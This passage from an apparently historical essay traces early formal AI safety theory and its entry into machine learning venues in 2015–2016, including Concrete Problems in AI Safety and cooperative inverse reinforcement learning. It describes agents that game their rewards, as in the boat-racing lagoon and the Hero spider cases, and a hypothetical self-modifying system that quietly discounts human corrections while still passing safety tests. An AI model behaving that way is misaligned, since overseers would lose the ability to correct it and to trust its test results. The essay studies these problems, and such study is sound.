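Leike thought he could either try to develop the missing theory, which many clever people had attempted for a long time, or use different tools. Since working agents already existed, he could build something, see where it failed and improve it. He also came to believe that safety researchers should be part of the project that builds AGI. He doubted that theory could make things go well just by informing the choice of algorithm, because he expected safety to depend on the whole training procedure.

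The neglect began before deep learning took off, since the papers by Dewey and by Ring and Orseau came out in 2011. Deep learning then added to the neglect by giving mainstream researchers a more productive subject. It also drew Leike away from the theory, and he was one of the few people who could have explained it to them.

### Venues, respectability and reputation

Much of the work was hard to come across. MIRI lists *The Value Learning Problem*, for example, as a January 2015 technical report that it edited in March 2016 and only then presented at an IJCAI workshop. Leike complained that the safety community produced a lot of vague blog posts, which are difficult to criticize or build on. He recommended using the terms of the machine learning literature and writing papers suitable for NeurIPS, since machine learning researchers were much more likely to engage with such papers.

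Working apart from the field also led to avoidable mistakes. A reviewer of the paper on late results listed research on delayed feedback that the paper had missed or misdescribed, and thought it could have used the standard framework instead of inventing its own. Soares answered that the usual methods failed on the problem the paper addressed, but admitted the notation was more unusual than necessary.

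Yet most of the reviewers who were given the papers in 2016 were unenthusiastic. Better venues would have brought MIRI more readers and earlier criticism, but probably would not have persuaded many of those readers. The venue may have mattered more for the Canberra group, which published its safety papers separately from its learning theory.

Some researchers doubted that AGI was a respectable subject. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Ray Kurzweil and the writer Vernor Vinge, who both predicted a technological singularity, at or beyond the "visionary fringe". Burden considers this scepticism reasonable because early predictions lacked both a formal framework and supporting observations. The formal papers supplied only the framework. By the end of the period, the subject was becoming more respectable. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, reported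 a public debate in which Russell and Soares faced the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin.

Open Philanthropy considered AI risk an outstanding cause and was looking for research to fund, so disbelief in the danger can't explain the 2016 verdict. Its advisers objected that the theory would be least useful if powerful AI arrived soon, which was in some ways the reverse of the usual objection.

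MIRI's reputation was a further obstacle. Its old name and the Singularity Summit had associated it with predictions like Kurzweil's. Open Philanthropy criticized MIRI for communicating in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways" and mentioned unprofessional behaviour by its staff. It believed that the way MIRI communicated had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, and had made some reluctant to work on safety in case others associated them with MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave no names or examples, so outsiders can't check how common these reactions were.

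The anonymous reviews offer little evidence that MIRI's manner put readers off the papers themselves. An adviser thought *Inductive Coherence*, the paper on probabilities that respect logic, was significantly better written than the average conference submission. A professor who disliked its approach was still enthusiastic about the general area and called the authors "smart guys", though with "no real computer science sensibilities". MIRI's manner also can't explain why mainstream researchers mostly ignored the safety papers from Hutter's group, since Hutter was an established professor without MIRI's reputation.

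### Authors with other aims

MIRI deliberately chose questions that mainstream researchers were not asking. Soares expected to achieve more on problems that didn't suit the established methods of computer science, because some of them might be easy but neglected. He called this picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". When a reviewer suggested work like double Q-learning, he agreed it was valuable but thought the existing field would do it anyway. He added that many of MIRI's problems didn't fit well in academia, which was part of the reason for having a separate institute.

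Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in comments he wrote before the review, saying that a difficult proof usually showed that MIRI was still confused about a subject. He expected the techniques that would eventually matter to have a simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. For him, progress meant stating a problem so clearly that future graduate students could see it was unsolved. He cited Armstrong's utility indifference as an example, even though the original version had failed completely.

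This is a reasonable view of research, but academic reviewers judge papers partly by their difficulty, and MIRI did little to explain the importance of its results in other ways. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* left out almost all of its AI motivation. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers noticed that *Inductive Coherence* gave no sign of being about safety. At the time of the review, Taylor was the only MIRI staff member with much practical experience in machine learning.

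MIRI did want to reach outsiders. It had submitted work to IJCAI, and Soares hoped the paper on HOL would encourage specialists in program verification to build tools for systems that change themselves. But verification is a different field with its own conferences, and most of these papers were not written for the people MIRI most needed to persuade, those training neural networks.

### Which causes mattered most

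The choice of questions probably explains this lack of attention more than anything else. The 2016 review comes close to testing this, because it removed several other obstacles. Experts had the papers in front of them, the advisers took the danger seriously, and Dewey knew the field from his time in Oxford. Most still couldn't see how the results would help with any system they expected people to build. Deep learning made this worse by showing that such a system might look nothing like a theorem prover or AIXI.

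Obscure venues and MIRI's reputation mainly reduced the number of people who read a paper at all. These factors may have mattered more before 2013, when the institute still had its old name and had published little mathematics. The review can't show whether they did, and it covered only recent work from one of the four groups. Reviewers might have judged *Safely Interruptible Agents* more favorably, because it dealt with two algorithms that machine learning researchers already used.

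A researcher training neural networks in 2014 lost little by not knowing about parametric polymorphism, but neglecting the underlying problems was more of a mistake, because they also appeared in trained agents. OpenAI trained an agent to race a boat in a video game that awarded points for hitting buoys along the track. The agent found a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing, and circled there collecting points without ever finishing the race. At DeepMind, Leike's team used a learned reward to train an agent on the Atari game *Hero*, which awards points for shooting spiders. The agent learned to stand next to a spider, begin to fire and turn away, because the learned reward counted a shot that was about to hit. The spider never died, so the agent could repeat this forever.

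In 2011, Ring and Orseau described agents that pursue a measure of success instead of success itself. Mainstream researchers rediscovered the problem by experiment a few years later, and found that they could partly fix it by having people keep giving feedback during training. They might have started looking sooner if they had read the theory, but they could not have learned from it which loopholes a neural network would find. Leike thought mainstream researchers didn't think enough about how people would use what they were building, and he didn't know why more professors weren't saying what Russell said.

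Soares largely agreed with the reviewers that people would probably build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reason. But he thought such systems would be very hard to make safe, and that basic research could still change which kind of AI came first. He has been wrong about the effect of research so far, since the most capable systems ten years later are still neural networks. If he was right about the difficulty of making such systems safe, the neglect of this research was more serious than the reviewers believed.

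## How safety research entered machine learning conferences in 2015 and 2016

In 2014 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a far larger audience than the formal papers had reached. In its best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly a million paperclips doesn't solve the problem, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has made a million and may convert the planet into equipment for counting them again.

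In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine could have any goal, however pointless, and developed Omohundro's argument about the drives that almost any goal would produce. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. Burden credits the book and the success of deep learning with drawing researchers and money to AI safety.

### A conference and an open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, AI researchers met economists, lawyers and safety theorists at a hotel in San Juan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Stuart Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, among the scientific organizers. The organizers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat a participant's statements without permission.

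One three-hour session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom and Musk gave talks, and Legg and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. The participants included prominent mainstream researchers, such as Richard Sutton, Ilya Sutskever and AAAI president Tom Dietterich. Armstrong, Dewey, Hibbard, Orseau and Soares came from the theoretical side, as did Nick Hay, a student of Russell who had long been interested in systems that learn human values. The list of participants includes neither Hutter nor any of his students in Canberra.

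The institute released an open letter on 11 January. CSER, the Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, reported more than 70 signatories that day in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, asked for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It didn't mention superintelligence or extinction, so people could sign it without accepting Bostrom's argument. LeCun evidently didn't accept that argument. Jack Clark, who writes an AI newsletter, quotes him as saying in mid-2016 that he didn't think AI would become an existential threat. Clark also reports that Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, called funding for work on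 "evil AI" a "massive misallocation of resources".

The agenda was cautious but still met some hostility. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which accompanied the letter, rejected the charge that its proposals were "anti-AI". The letter led to Musk's grants, which helped pay for both papers described below.

### Workshops and a new centre

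In 2016 safety researchers held workshops at the two largest machine learning conferences. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, invited papers for the first, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", held at ICML in New York on 23 June. The second was held at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December. According to its abstract, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, it concerned when a system that has performed well will continue to do so, with self-driving cars and automated surgery as examples.

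CSER, which studies threats to human survival, co-sponsored the NIPS workshop to make safety part of the wider machine learning field and give researchers somewhere to publish. The workshop had 29 papers, which was a lot for this subject but few for NIPS. Almost 6,000 people attended the conference (Krakovna, 2016, *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*).

The theorists also sought a machine learning audience. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute scheduled their *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* in Berkeley to end just before ICML. At UAI that summer, members of the network presented *Safely Interruptible Agents* and the grain of truth paper. The Future of Humanity Institute described attending NIPS, ICML and similar conferences as part of a strategy for "deeper integration with the wider ML community".

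Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley on 29 August 2016, with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). That is about $1.1 million a year, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI that year. The funder explained that an academic centre could help establish safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). A student could now work on safety under a well-known professor without joining a specialized institute.

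### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out research that people could begin with existing systems. It covered accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. Four of the six authors, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, were also the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy that year, so they knew MIRI's theoretical work well when they chose a different approach.

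They illustrated their five problems with an office cleaning robot. The table matches each problem to the closest earlier work by the theorists.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Closest earlier work | Do they cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase to clean faster | Armstrong's 2012 post on agents with reduced impact | Yes |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | The delusion box, and Hibbard's and Everitt's responses to it | Yes |
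| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object | Dewey's value learner, which can seek evidence about its goal | Yes, but under reward hacking |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | The Canberra group's work on exploration | No |
| Distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor | None close | |

A natural way to prevent side effects is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings:

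$$\text{score} = \text{reward} - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

Here *d* measures how far the present state of the office, *s*<sub>t</sub>, is from its initial state, *s*<sub>0</sub>, and λ sets the size of the penalty. But the robot would then also resist changes made by other people, such as a worker moving a chair. Comparing the office with how it would look if the robot had stood still is better, but standing still isn't always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designers also have to choose *d*. Depending on their choice, a spinning fan may count as unchanging or constantly changing.

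Another idea was to penalize the robot for having influence, using a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent controls its future. But this measure can miss large effects, since a button that cuts off power to a million homes has only two settings and so counts as one bit of control. The penalty might also lead a robot to smash a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

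The reward hacking section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws on the theorists more than the other sections do. One defence it suggests is to penalize an agent for planning to replace its reward function, while the original function is still in use. Amodei and colleagues cite Hibbard and the self-modification paper by Everitt and colleagues for similar ideas. The paper also proposes more realistic versions of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, such as a physics simulation in which an agent can bend the light that reaches its camera.

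For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested training an agent that sees its reward only occasionally. For example, an agent playing Atari might see its score in a few games and learn to predict it in the rest. Leike and his co-authors used a related method in their backflip experiment the following year.

About 20 of the 170 references in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the theorists in this history. The paper does not cite *Corrigibility*. It mentions several of MIRI's papers on logic and decision-making only in a short survey of related work, which describes MIRI's approach as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning. Amodei and colleagues name informal posts by Steinhardt and Christiano as inspiration for parts of the paper.

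### A robot that doesn't know the reward

Russell's group took a more mathematical approach. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had helped to develop around 1998, infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behavior. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with using it to give robots human values. If a person wanted coffee in the morning, a robot that copied their reward function would want coffee for itself. A robot that only watched an expert make coffee might also never learn what to do when something went wrong.

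They turned the problem into a game between a person and a robot:

1. At the start, chance selects a state of the world and a number or set of numbers, θ, that determines the reward function. Only the person learns θ, but the robot knows how likely each value is.
2. In each round, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did.
3. Both players get the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and θ. The world then moves to its next state.

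The robot always aims to maximize the person's reward, and gets better at it as it learns θ. Because the person and the robot share this reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses as its main example a person who wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, for instance, staples are worth slightly more.

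| The person makes | Value | The robot's average estimate of θ | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.22 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert who considered only the current round would make two staples. A person who instead makes one of each gives up 0.02 immediately but shows the robot that both items matter, and gains about 4 overall. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a robot shouldn't assume people will demonstrate a task in the most efficient way.

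They tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of reward parameters. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who was trying to teach the robot also visited other rewarding places, and the robot then performed better.

They also proved that finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to a planning problem for a single agent. The robot needs to track only the state of the world and its beliefs about θ, not the entire history. This makes the calculation exponentially easier than for cooperative games in general, though it can still be very hard.

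### Compared with Dewey's value learner

Dewey's agent also has a fixed goal and is uncertain about which utility function is right. But he treated people as part of the environment and left the designers to write a rule for what each possible history implies about human values. In the Berkeley game, the rule follows from an assumption about how the person chooses:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\, \pi^{H}(a \mid \theta)$$

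The robot's belief in θ after seeing action *a* is proportional to its earlier belief multiplied by the probability that a person with that θ would choose *a*. This rule replaces the hardest part of Dewey's formula with something researchers can study and test. But if the assumption about how people choose actions is wrong, the robot will learn the wrong values.

Some of the earlier difficulties remain. The true reward has to be among those the robot considers, and the person is assumed to know it. The best joint strategy also requires the person and the robot to agree in advance on how to interpret each other's actions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality".

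In a separate paper, the same group explored how uncertainty about the reward can also give a robot a reason to accept being switched off. If a robot thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, going ahead has an expected value of 0. Letting a well-informed person stop it whenever the plan is bad raises the expected value to 0.5. But this incentive disappears once the robot is certain it knows what the person wants, even if it is mistaken. Soares and colleagues had given a similar reason for doubting that uncertainty would make an agent corrigible.

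*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has 26 references, of which only *Superintelligence* came from the network. The paper traces the problem to a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It also cites a textbook example by Russell and Norvig, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt repeatedly dumps and cleans up the same dirt. The paper doesn't mention Dewey, although he and Russell had written the research priorities together.

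### How much the theory mattered

The argument that the formal work caused the change relies on *Superintelligence*, which used Dewey's formalism and helped bring in Musk. People from the network also helped organize the Puerto Rico conference. But most of this influence came from Bostrom's arguments and the theorists' contacts, and hardly any of it depended on a theorem.

Machine learning researchers also had their own reasons to worry about reliability. Amodei and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Google engineers on the hidden difficulties of maintaining machine learning systems and Léon Bottou's invited talk at ICML 2015, "Two high stakes challenges in machine learning". Such work would probably have led to research on distributional shift even without Bostrom's writing or the research on AIXI.

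There is better evidence that the theory prepared people for this work. Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei had all discussed MIRI's ideas with its staff by 2013. Legg, Orseau and Krakovna commented in detail on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Dewey and two current or former MIRI researchers took part in discussions. The delusion box also provided the paper with a ready-made experiment. At MIRI, Taylor (2016) and her colleagues were restating the theory's concerns as machine learning problems. They asked how to get a machine learning system to find a cure for Parkinson's disease without side effects such as filling the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere, and cited Soares and Armstrong on why simple objectives fail.

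The Berkeley paper is the best evidence that mainstream researchers worked without the theory, because they could develop a model of value learning from robotics, economics and Russell's earlier work. Amodei and colleagues also avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligence, the theorists' usual subject, because they thought these could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions".

However, reference lists can understate how much a paper draws on earlier work, because researchers often cite the most convenient recent source. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments from DeepMind, credits the problem of side effects to Amodei and colleagues and "reward gaming" to a 2016 post by Jack Clark and Amodei. Leike, Orseau, Everitt and Legg, who co-wrote the paper, knew the older theory well.

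On balance, the theory prepared some of the people who brought safety into machine learning, and it contributed substantially to reward hacking, one of their five problems. These researchers mostly did not use its mathematics. Deep learning and Bostrom's book probably had more influence on when safety entered the field.

### What researchers cited in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use the definitions and theorems from the early formal papers in their own proofs. Examples include the 2025 work on the grain of truth problem and tiling agents, and Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent with mentors. These researchers are a small part of a much larger field.

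*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, ICML 2026) uses older papers as sources for concepts. It cites Orseau and Ring's 2011 paper for the idea of an agent that modifies itself, Omohundro and Bostrom on why agents with different goals might seek the same resources, and Soares and colleagues on corrigibility. This single example doesn't show how common such citations are.

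Wang and colleagues use these ideas to describe the danger of a hypothetical system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually rewrites itself to give the corrections less weight. The system may continue to perform well and pass its safety tests, but later corrections will barely change what it does. This danger is different from deliberate resistance to correction.
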